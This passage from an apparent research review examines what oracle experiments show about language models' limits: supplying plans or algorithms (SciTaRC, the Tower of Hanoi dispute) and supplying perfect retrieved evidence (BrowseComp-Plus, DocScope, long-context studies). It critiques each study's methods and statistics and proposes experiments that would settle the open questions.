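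Success rates were higher in programming, ranging from 20.9% to 47.3% on shared unsolved problems. Li and Goyal also made models answer immediately after the opening. On its own unsolved problems, DeepMath-1.5B scored 35.9% this way and 36.2% when it could keep reasoning, so its own reasoning added almost nothing. R1-Llama-8B improved from 44.3% to 54.4% when it could keep reasoning.

In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used all 5,000 MATH test problems, not only the unsolved ones. They cut a stronger model's solution at three points and had a weaker model finish it. They chose each point by how much of the stronger model's total uncertainty came before it, not by length.

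| Opening written by | Finished by | Weaker model alone | Early cut | Middle cut | Late cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-1B | 36.3% | 41.8% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 63.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Gemma-3-1B | 36.3% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.8% | 42.2% | 46.3% | 50.1% |

Longer openings always helped more than shorter ones, but LLaMA-3.1-8B did worse with a short opening from either stronger model than it did alone. It gained much more from Gemma-3-4B's openings than from LLaMA-3.1-70B's, which counts against Lu and colleagues' explanation that handoffs fail partly because of differences between model families. Some of the openings given to the weaker models also contained mistakes, since Gemma-3-4B solved only 68.1% of the problems itself and LLaMA-3.1-70B solved 60.8%.

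Programming agents benefit more consistently. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model take over software repairs that a stronger model had begun. In one version, the weaker model received the edited files and the full record of the stronger model's actions and reasoning, and in another it received only the edited files.

| Weaker model | Alone | With edits only | With edits and record | Stronger model alone |
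|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 60.9% | 65.6% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.6% | 75.4% | 81.0% | 85.8% |

The edits helped because they were finished work. The record added another five or six points, so these models could use a stronger model's reasoning to continue a task. This is compatible with Li and Goyal's results, because Haiku and Luna could complete more than half of these repairs alone, whereas Li and Goyal kept only problems that a model almost never solved.

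A record of another model's work can also lower a strong model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.7% of repairs alone. When it took over from Luna, it solved 79.7% with only Luna's edits and 67.5% with both the edits and the record of Luna's work. The model and the edited files were the same in both cases, so Sol's ability to do the remaining steps cannot explain the 12-point difference.

### Hand-written plans for scientific tables

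Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) apply the full argument from a correct plan to an execution limit in *SciTaRC*. They wrote 371 questions about tables in recent scientific papers, mainly on AI. One question asks which language is hardest for the speech model Qwen2-Audio, and which other models have a different hardest language. Answering it requires averaging several scores for each language, finding the lowest average, and repeating this for every other model in the table.

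Each question comes with a hand-written plan that uses five operations. SELECT retrieves values, COMPUTE calculates or compares them, LOOP repeats steps, IF makes steps conditional, and RETURN gives the answer. The average plan has about ten instructions, and the longest has 27. A language model judges the answers against a key. In a check on 245 questions, its judgments matched people's at least 95% of the time.

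Wang and colleagues gave these questions to four models. In the own-plan condition, each model wrote a plan in the same notation and then carried it out in a fresh conversation. Qwen2.5-Coder answered by writing Python programs, and the other three answered in words.

| Model | Unassisted | Own plan | Own plan minus unassisted | Oracle plan | Oracle minus own plan | Oracle minus unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
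| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21.3% | 23.2% | +1.9 | 27.5% | +4.3 | +6.2 |
| DS-R1-Distill-32B | 41.5% | 36.1% | −5.4 | 45.8% | +9.7 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 44.7% | 34.8% | −10.0 | 45.3% | +10.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-80B | 49.3% | 41.8% | −7.5 | 49.1% | +7.3 | −0.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models face an "execution bottleneck", because none scored above about 49% even with a correct plan. They also conclude that following a plan has a **compliance cost**. The three general-purpose models did worse with their own plans than with none, and Qwen3-80B gained nothing from correct ones. The researchers suggest that a rigid procedure disrupts a model's usual reasoning, especially on easier questions, which can cancel the benefit of a better strategy.

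### What the plans leave to the model

The argument for an execution bottleneck relies on an earlier analysis of errors made without a plan. Wang and colleagues sorted 98 wrong answers by the first error that the model did not recover from. In 73% of them, the model had misunderstood the question or the table. Calculation errors accounted for 17%, wrong table entries for 7%, and forgotten intermediate results for 3%. They argue that a correct plan removes the misunderstandings, so any remaining errors must come from execution.

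But all 98 answers came from DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, which scored 73.6% and was not included in the experiment with plans. The four models that received plans were much weaker, with unassisted scores between 21% and 49%, and their errors may have had different causes. Without a similar analysis of their answers, it is unclear how many misunderstandings the plans could have removed.

The plans also leave the model to interpret parts of the tables. One step for the Qwen2-Audio question reads "SELECT LLM accuracy in all settings". The table has several groups of results, and each cell contains two scores, so the model has to work out which numbers to select. Another plan involves selecting "all model families" and ordering the members of each by size, but it does not specify which models belong together. A mistake at either point would count as an execution error, even though the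 model had misunderstood the table.

Two of the five example plans in Wang and colleagues' paper also return less than the answer key contains. For the Qwen2-Audio question, the key gives the other models and the hardest language for each, but the plan returns only the models' names. In the other case, the key gives the names of certain models and the measure and translation direction on which they did best, and the plan again returns only the names.

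This could affect the scores, because the judge's instructions allow at most half marks for an answer with a missing component, and Wang and colleagues count half marks as wrong. A model could follow either plan exactly and still fail. The judge may have been lenient about details in parentheses, and five plans are too few to estimate how common the problem is. If people carried out all 371 plans and submitted the results to the same judge, their score would show how much of the remaining error comes from the plans and the scoring.

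### What counts as an execution failure

Wang and colleagues call a question an execution failure if the model got it wrong in both the own-plan and oracle conditions. They call it a plan failure if the model got it wrong with its own plan but right with the correct one. They assign both labels without looking at what the model did, so an execution failure could come from a misread table, an incomplete plan, or a correct answer that the judge rejected. It could also be a question that the model answered correctly in the unassisted condition.

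The labels also leave out questions that the model solved with its own plan and failed with the correct one. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the paper reports execution failures on over 65% of questions and plan failures on about 12%. The missing figure follows from these numbers and the accuracies:

- wrong with the correct plan: 100 − 27.5 = 72.5%
- wrong with both plans: about 65%
- wrong with the correct plan and right with its own: 72.5 − 65 = about 7.5%

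The plan failures give nearly the same result. The correct plan rescued about 12% of questions, but the score rose by only 4.3 points, so the model must have lost about 7.7% of questions (12 − 4.3).

| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Right with the correct plan | Wrong with the correct plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with its own plan | about 15.5% | about 7.7% | 23.2% |
| Wrong with its own plan | about 12% | about 65% | 76.8% |
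| Total | 27.5% | 72.5% | 100% |

The loss of 7% to 8% amounts to roughly 28 questions, or a third of those the model had solved with its own plan. The prompts in the two conditions differed only in the plan. Run-to-run noise may explain many of these losses, but if so, it also produced some of the apparent plan failures.

Qwen2.5-Coder's failures may also have come from the requirement to write code. DeepSeek-V3.2, without its thinking mode, scored 69.3% when it worked in words and 36.1% when it had to write Python programs. Scientific tables seem hard to process in code because their format is untidy, so a failure in code does not show that the model could not carry out the same steps in words.

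The supposed ceiling of 49% is only the best oracle score among the four models. GPT-5 reached 76.8% on the same benchmark without a plan. Evidence that accuracy falls as plans get longer supports the idea that execution matters, since a longer plan offers more opportunities for mistakes. But questions that need longer plans may also be harder to understand.

### The size of the compliance cost

The drop in the own-plan condition is poor evidence of a compliance cost because the models' own plans may have been wrong, which could explain the whole drop. Qwen3-30B lost 10.0 points when it worked from its own plan and gained 10.5 when it received a correct one.

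The comparison between the oracle and unassisted conditions has a different weakness. In the unassisted condition, the prompt let general-purpose models think step by step as they liked. In the oracle condition, it added a plan, a guide to the notation and an instruction to follow the plan carefully, any of which could have affected the score. Qwen3-80B gave 182 correct answers in the oracle condition and 183 in the unassisted condition. There was no benefit on average, but these totals aren't enough to tell whether some harm canceled a benefit.

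Lost questions, which a model answers correctly without help but gets wrong with it, are more informative. In an additional experiment, Wang and colleagues put two worked examples in the prompt along with the correct plan. They report how many questions each model got wrong in this condition after answering them correctly in the original unassisted one. The number of rescued questions, which went from wrong to right, can be calculated from this count and the two accuracies.

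| Model | Right unassisted, out of 369 | Right with examples and plan | Rescued | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 164 | 176 | 64 | 52 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 111 | 120 | 66 | 57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 127 | 108 | 52 | 71 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 72 | 130 | 76 | 18 |

Llama-3.3-70B failed more than half of the questions it had previously answered correctly, though the plan may not be the cause. The examples alone reduced the model's accuracy from 34.4% to 29.0%, and adding the plan brought it to 29.3%. Without repeated runs, there is also no way to tell how many of the failures were due to chance. The failures make it plausible that complying with a plan hurts performance, but they don't show by how much.

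Liu and colleagues give a clearer example of how a plan can hurt performance. Across repeated runs without a plan, each of their four models consistently solved between 4 and 16 software problems that it failed with the standard plan. In the cases they examined, the plan told the model to write a test reproducing the bug. The model wrote an incorrect test, then kept changing its patch to pass it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though it may have remembered the solution from training. A generally sound plan can therefore hurt a model that does one of the plan's optional steps badly.

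### Runs that would settle the question

*SciTaRC* shows that plan quality matters. With the same prompt wording, Qwen3-30B answered 39 more questions correctly when given correct plans than when using its own, and DS-R1-Distill-32B answered 36 more. Both gains would pass McNemar's test at the 0.05 level regardless of which individual questions changed. The study also shows that these models still have an error rate of 51% to 73% with correct plans in this notation, but it does not establish how much of that error comes from execution.

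The most useful further run would supply the correct plan and the correct values for every SELECT step. If Qwen3-80B then answered nearly all the questions, its main difficulty would be finding and interpreting table entries. If it still missed about half, and people following the same plans did not, the cause would probably be calculation or keeping track of the steps. That result would be much better evidence for an execution bottleneck in the sense Wang and colleagues intend.

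Testing whether the instruction to follow the plan lowers the score requires another run, in which the model gets the same correct plan but may depart from it. If Qwen3-80B scored clearly above 49.1% over several repetitions, the instruction would have been lowering its score. Giving the model a plan for a different question, with the same permission to depart from it, would show whether the model was using the plan's content or only benefiting from a less restrictive prompt.

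## The Tower of Hanoi dispute: when the correct algorithm does not help

The hand-written plans for scientific tables may have been incomplete. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle avoids this problem because a short algorithm solves it at every size. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that language models did no better on the puzzle when the prompt contained this algorithm. A public argument about the reason followed.

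### The puzzle

The puzzle has three pegs and *N* disks of different sizes, which start stacked on the first peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one.

The largest disk can reach the third peg only when all the others are on the middle peg or have otherwise left its path, and the shortest solution has three parts: move the *N* − 1 smaller disks to the middle peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, then move the smaller disks on top of it. As *An Introduction to Discrete Mathematics* (2026) explains, moving the smaller disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the same method applies again, down to a single disk. If *M*(*N*) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

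*M*(*N*) = 2 × *M*(*N* − 1) + 1, with *M*(1) = 1

which works out to 2ᴺ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, 8 take 255, 10 take 1,023 and 15 take 32,767. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution but adds nothing to the method.

### The Apple experiment

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used this puzzle and three others to test models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but unnecessary moves were allowed.

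Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. The models began to fail at seven or eight, and with a few more disks their accuracy was close to zero. Shojaee and colleagues then added pseudocode for the three-part method to the prompt. Accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The researchers had expected a gain because finding a solution should take much more computation than carrying one out. They concluded that the models were limited in following logical steps as well as in finding solutions, and wrote in the abstract that models "fail to use explicit algorithms".

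*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, draws a broader conclusion. It takes the puzzle results as a sign that such models are very unlikely to lead to human-level general intelligence, though it concedes that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

The experiment could have missed a moderate gain. A gain can show up only at sizes where the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, here about seven to nine disks. With 25 answers in each condition, the difference between two scores near 50% has a margin of error of about 28 points. A list that goes wrong at move 40 also gets the same score as one that goes wrong at move 200, so the algorithm could have delayed the first mistake considerably without changing the score.

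The prompt also told the models that they "can use" the pseudocode as a scratchpad, but did not tell them to follow it. Some may have worked in their usual way and failed without trying to carry out the supplied procedure.

### Why there was no gain, and why the models failed

Critics and later researchers have offered several explanations, which predict different results in other experiments.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
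|---|---|
| Models cannot follow the supplied steps | They fail even when asked for only one move, and an unfamiliar algorithm does not help them either |
| Models already know the algorithm | They can state it or program it without help, and an unfamiliar algorithm does help |
| Small errors add up | They usually get single moves right, and correcting errors at each move lets them solve larger puzzles |
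| The answer is too long | Their lists are correct as far as they go but stop early, and asking for a few moves at a time prevents the collapse |

As in the ferry example, already knowing the procedure would explain why supplying the algorithm did not help, but not the failures. Accumulating errors and long answers could explain the failures, but a model that didn't know the algorithm should still have done better with it on smaller puzzles. Only an inability to follow steps would explain both results by itself, so good evidence for a combination of the other explanations would weaken the case for it.

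### Evidence that the models knew the algorithm

In a two-disk example in Shojaee and colleagues' appendix, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recalls "the standard algorithm for Tower of Hanoi" and writes out all three parts. When explaining why they did not let the models run code, the researchers also acknowledge that the training data probably contains standard implementations of solutions to these puzzles. A model that remembers the solution does not need to search for it, which undermines the reason they gave for expecting a gain.

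The most widely shared evidence came from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. The comment reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens but gives no success rates, and a footnote says there were too few trials for a strong statistical test.

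Lawsen later called the comment "obvious satire" in a post quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, and the technology site The Decoder reports that Lawsen called it a joke filled with errors. The result for 15 disks is still plausible, since the program is a textbook exercise and anyone can repeat the test, but the comment alone is weak evidence for it.

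A working program shows that a model can state the algorithm exactly, but not that it can carry out the steps itself, because a computer does that. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point in their revised paper, comparing tool use to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. According to The Decoder, Lawrence Chan of the evaluation organization METR asks why anyone should judge a language model alone when products such as ChatGPT include a code interpreter. His question is a fair one about which system to evaluate, but it is unrelated to why the pseudocode failed to help.

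### The second puzzle

Shojaee and colleagues answered the objection about prior knowledge with a second experiment. In Checker Jumping, *n* red checkers and *n* blue checkers stand at opposite ends of a row with one empty space between them, and the two colors must swap places. A checker may slide forward into the empty space or jump forward into it over one checker of the other color. The shortest solution takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 for four checkers a side. The researchers considered this puzzle less familiar to the models, so providing an algorithm should have helped if familiarity explained the first result. They again found no meaningful gain.

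This would be a good test if the prompt had contained an algorithm comparable to the Hanoi pseudocode, which determines every move. The Checker Jumping pseudocode describes a backtracking search, which tries each possible move in turn and goes back when it reaches a dead end. The model must still discover which moves lead to the goal, and might have to write out many failed attempts first if it follows the pseudocode faithfully. This oracle therefore does not meet the completeness premise, one of the five in the argument from a correct plan to an execution limit. The lack of a gain is unsurprising, even for a model that can follow instructions well.

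Pushkin and Abbé (2026) supplied a direct strategy in *LEAD*. It lists a few arrangements that make the puzzle unsolvable and instructs the model to make any legal move that avoids them. Testing the 2025 models with this strategy would have been a much better check on whether unfamiliar instructions help.

### Output length

Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write. The full list then has these lengths:

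| Disks | Moves | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

At this rate, a model limited to 64,000 tokens cannot list the solution for 13 disks. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) assume 8 tokens per move and also put the limit at about 13 disks. They note that the reasoning before the answer counts toward the same token limit. In response to this concern, Shojaee and colleagues removed all Hanoi results above 12 disks from the revised version of their paper.

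Lawsen's comment acknowledges that the limit does not explain a collapse at eight disks. Lawsen suggests instead that models choose to stop early, and quotes an output from someone else's replication: "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." That may well happen with large puzzles. In Shojaee and colleagues' experiment, however, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten, so those lists contained mistakes and were not just unfinished.

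Length could still have had an indirect effect. Beyond a certain number of disks, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles grew, even though they had plenty of tokens left. If a model shortens its reasoning because the answer looks long, it may make an early mistake.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation more directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. The number of tokens per request also fell on the largest puzzles, although no single request required a long answer. This is good evidence that output length is not the main cause of failure at that size.

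This result does not show that the model was unable to follow the algorithm, because the researchers don't mention giving it a strategy. A model that starts in the middle of a puzzle also has to work out its next move from the positions of the disks, while someone continuing their own solution may already know it. In another version, two copies of the model took turns, and they began to struggle with only four disks. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal. Under the earlier definitions, this is closer to a planning failure than an execution failure.

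Asking for fewer moves at a time also leaves the total number of moves unchanged. With eight disks, the model still has to get all 255 right, so the experiment does not rule out an accumulation of errors.

### Accumulating errors

Khan and colleagues apply the compounding formula to the puzzle. A model that gets each move right with 99.99% probability would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time. They argue that one might therefore expect the collapse from a reliable but imperfect model.

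The formula fits the Apple results badly if accuracy per move stays constant. A first mistake around move 50 suggests an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, a model would complete the 31 moves for five disks only 53% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed them. It sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks before its first mistake, but made a mistake before move 50 with 12 disks. The error rate must therefore depend on the size of the puzzle or change during the solution, as it did in the running-sum experiments.

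Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different formula. They assume that a model gives slightly wrong weights to the parts of its text, that the resulting errors are related and grow together, and that an answer goes wrong when their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: *r*, a noise rate, and *q*, roughly the number of ways in which the answer can go wrong. When *q* is 2, it reduces to

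accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r* × *c*²))

where *c* is the number of moves. The difference from compounding is easiest to see if both formulas give an accuracy of 50% at 100 moves.

| Moves | Constant error rate | Raju and Netrapalli's formula, *q* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

Accuracy stays high for longer and then drops more steeply. A sudden collapse can therefore come from errors that build up steadily, even if there is no puzzle size at which the model loses the ability to reason.

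To test the formula on the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk solution. They shuffled the labels on the disks so that a memorized list would be wrong, and gave the models a rule for which disk to move. Under this rule, the model writes the move number in binary and finds the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the last 1 is in the third place from the right and the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, and the formula's curve fitted the results well.

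A good fit is only moderate evidence for Raju and Netrapalli's explanation, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match many gradual declines. They report that a version with unrelated errors fits about as well but requires values of *q* that are harder to interpret. They also had no condition without the rule, so the experiment does not measure an oracle gain.

Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero to test whether randomness in its choice of words caused the failures. At that setting it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, whereas with normal sampling it solved 18.2% of them and failed completely at nine disks. Randomness was evidently not the main problem. But a temperature of zero does not make a model's internal calculations more accurate, so this result does not rule out the kind of error that Raju and Netrapalli describe.

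A puzzle's difficulty for a model depends on more than the number of moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a river-crossing puzzle with 100 pairs of people and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. Some moves must be much easier for a model than others.

### One move at a time with the strategy supplied

If models make occasional mistakes but can apply the algorithm, checking each move should allow them to solve much larger puzzles. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this approach to solve a 20-disk puzzle, which requires 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. In each request, the model received the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the resulting position.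 Software passed that position to the next request.

For each move, they collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, and they discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, mistakes are independent and all wrong answers agree with one another, the vote with a lead of *k* is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

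At an error rate of one in a thousand, a run of this length without voting would contain about a thousand mistakes. With a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole run succeeds 99.9% of the time. The actual run had no mistakes.

This result rules out the strongest version of the claim that models cannot follow the algorithm, because even a small model applied the supplied strategy correctly almost every time. The error rate per move also stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. The software contributed to the improvement in the final result as well, by keeping track of the position, removing all earlier moves from view and correcting mistakes by voting. There was no run without the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues mention that models suggest this strategy most often when nobody supplies one, which is further evidence that the Apple pseudocode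 gave the models little new information.

Pushkin and Abbé tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, on both puzzles with a strategy in the prompt. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate on any single move was at most 8%, which is low enough for voting to work. In most of its mistakes, it chose the wrong move even though it had the strategy.

On Checker Jumping, most of o4-mini's mistakes came after it had chosen a correct move. When it wrote out the new row, it often left one checker out of a long block of the same color. These errors were concentrated on a few positions where it was wrong more than half the time, so voting selected the wrong answer. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, as the Hanoi disks already are, though they did not test this. If numbering helped, part of the apparent execution limit would be due to the notation.

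Asking for one move at a time could also make each move harder to get right. At the most difficult position with 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 chose the correct move half the time when its answer began with that move, but every time when its answer began two moves earlier. Pushkin and Abbé therefore asked for eight moves at a time from overlapping starting points whenever single-move answers differed, and chose the move by a vote among the longer answers. With 13 checkers a side, o4-mini's success rate rose from zero to 76%. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 a side, which take 323 moves. The models in the Apple study had collapsed at about 24 moves, but the models, instructions and procedure all differ, so the comparison does not show how much a better strategy helps.

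Newer models also plan much better without such support. Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 newly created planning tasks and checked the solutions with a validation tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planning program solved 234, and GPT-5 performed about as well as the conventional programs. These results make the 2025 puzzle scores a poor guide to what current models can plan, although the tasks differ from the Tower of Hanoi.

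### What the zero gain can support

Giving the models the Tower of Hanoi algorithm did not improve their scores, which is evidence that they did not fail because they lacked it. Since they could also recite the algorithm, the best explanation for the lack of improvement is that they already knew it. The low scores show that the models could not reliably write out a long solution in one answer, and later experiments point to accumulating errors as a large part of the reason. The scores do not show that the models were unable to use an algorithm they were given, because the experiment never supplied a complete one that they didn't already know.

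An experiment on that question would need a puzzle with a simple solution that the models do not know. Changing the rules of the Tower of Hanoi might produce one, for example by allowing moves only between neighboring pegs, which makes the usual solution illegal. The evaluator would first check that the models cannot write a working program for the new version, then give them the correct method and start with puzzles that take only a few moves. If accuracy rose on these short puzzles, the models could use an algorithm they had lacked, and any later collapse on longer puzzles would need another explanation. If accuracy did not rise on the short puzzles, and people given the same instructions succeeded, Shojaee and colleagues' conclusion would have much better support.

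## Correct evidence: what remains after perfect retrieval

Giving a model the right documents can raise its score far more than giving it the right algorithm for a familiar puzzle. The model can usually produce the algorithm without help, but it lacks the information in a document it was not trained on.

Many systems answer questions from documents in two steps. A search program, or retriever, picks documents that look relevant, and a language model reads them and answers. To test the second step alone, evaluators replace the search results with documents that people have labeled as containing the evidence. If accuracy rises a lot, they conclude that retrieval was the weak step. They attribute the remaining errors to how the model uses the evidence.

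### From 15% to 93%

BrowseComp is a set of hard fact-finding questions that normally require searching the live web. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) turned 830 of them into *BrowseComp-Plus*, a test with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each question, OpenAI's o3 model looked for web pages that supported the known answer. Annotators then checked whether the pages were enough to answer the whole question, and added others where they were not. On average, a question has about six of these evidence documents.

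GPT-4.1's accuracy depended heavily on how it got its evidence.

| How GPT-4.1 got its evidence | Accuracy | Gain from switching to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 14.58% | 78.9 points |
| A stronger retriever (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) | 35.42% | 58.1 points |
| The stronger retriever and a tool for opening whole documents | 43.61% | 49.9 points |
| All the evidence documents, with no search needed | 93.49% | |

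The oracle gain ranges from 50 to 79 points, depending on which search the oracle replaces. Part of the gain comes from the model seeing more of each document. Ordinary searches returned only the first 512 tokens of each result, and for 13.5% of questions the answer appeared only after that point in every document that contained it.

A large gain does not necessarily mean that a better search engine is needed, either. With the same strong retriever, GPT-5 scored 70.12% and Qwen3-32B scored 10.36%. GPT-5 searched about 22 times per question and found 79% of the evidence documents, while Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average and found 8%. When given the evidence directly, Qwen3-32B answered 83.25% of questions correctly. Chen and colleagues conclude that its main weakness is combining reasoning with search, which a better retriever would only partly fix.

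GPT-4.1 still missed 54 questions even with the evidence in its prompt. Annotators reviewed all 54 and confirmed that the documents contained enough information to answer them, and Chen and colleagues attribute every miss to faulty reasoning. The review rules out missing evidence, but it doesn't rule out that the model failed to find the evidence in the prompt. Six documents of average length for this collection total more than 30,000 words, and a model that overlooked one necessary sentence would also fail.

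Qwen3-32B missed 139 questions when given the evidence. In 50 of those cases, the documents were too long for its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. More than a third of its errors therefore don't show how well it uses evidence it can read. On the 780 questions whose documents fit, it was right 88.6% of the time.

The high oracle scores are also partly due to the choice of questions. Chen and colleagues started with the original set of 1,266 and dropped any question for which o3 could not supply evidence, they could not download the pages, or annotators could not confirm that the evidence was sufficient.

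### Finding a page and reading it

On other benchmarks, models have more to do after retrieval. On HERB (2025), which tests search through varied company records, no model scored perfectly even when given the exact evidence. This shortfall is easier to examine in *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has 15,000 human-written questions about charts, tables and complex page layouts in real PDF files. Sourati and colleagues tested nine models on 1,452 of the questions and gave half credit for partly correct answers. These are the results for five of the models.

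| Model | Question only | Right pages only | Top three search results | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 81.7% | 74.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 80.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 74.0% | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 13.2% | 73.9% | 66.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 70.5% | 51.7% | 46.1% |

Even with the right pages, the best-scoring model, Claude Opus 5.5, lost 18.3% of the available credit. Much of the remaining error seems to come from misreading the pages. Tables in financial reports were the hardest material, and GPT-5.4 scored only 27.7% on them with the right pages. When Sourati and colleagues added a typed copy of the relevant table, GPT-5.4's score rose to 68.5%. On tables from academic papers, the same addition raised the score by only 5.7 points. The typed copy also shows the model which table to use, so the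 gain reflects help with both finding the table on the page and reading it.

Feng and colleagues separated these steps in *DocScope*, whose documents average 51 pages. They gave four models the right pages, then added the locations of the relevant regions on those pages, and finally added the facts stated in those regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 70% of the questions correctly when given the whole document. The right pages raised its score by 4.1 points, the regions added little, and the facts brought it to 92.0%. Qwen3-VL-235B started at about 50% and gained 11.6 points from the right pages. Ministral3-8B, the weakest of the four, rose from 36% to 78.6% with all three kinds of information.

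Supplying the relevant facts produced the largest gain for every model. Feng and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is extracting facts from a page, which agrees with the result for typed tables. The order in which they supplied information could affect how much of the gain is attributed to each step, and a list of relevant facts can come close to stating the answer. But a separate manual check also supports their conclusion, finding that 76.5% of the errors models made after locating roughly the right place on the page were misreadings of a table, chart or piece of text.

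The small gain from the regions does not show that knowing where to look was a minor difficulty, because Feng and colleagues described each region to the model in text, as the coordinates of a box. A model that cannot match coordinates to places in an image would gain nothing from them, even if its main difficulty were knowing where to look. Supplying an enlarged image of the region would be a better test.

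Unexpectedly, receiving the right pages sometimes lowered the stronger models' scores on a later step, in which they had to draw boxes around their evidence. With the whole document, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drew two large boxes around most of a table, which happened to include the row it needed. With only the right page, it drew one small box around the wrong row. GPT-5.4 did the same on a financial table. Given the right pages, the models apparently drew smaller boxes than they could place accurately.

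### Input length as a hidden second change

Replacing a 51-page document with its two relevant pages shows the model where the evidence is and removes 49 pages of other material. If accuracy rises, either change could be the cause.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to measure the second change alone. They took short problems, put the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays by Paul Graham. They used sets of school math, multiple-choice and programming questions, and a simple task of adding three numbers from a list of 50.

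To check that the models could still retrieve the evidence, Du and colleagues asked them in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Across the tasks and models, performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, although the prompts were well within the models' official length limits.

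Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces in case the essays had distracted the models, but accuracy still fell. In one example, a model wrote that x2 equals 100 and x3 equals x2 + 46, then wrote that it could not calculate x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

A stricter test masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it. The only remaining difference from the short prompt was the distance from the evidence to the question, which was as much as 30,000 positions.

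| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30,000-token gap | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30,000-token gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School math | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

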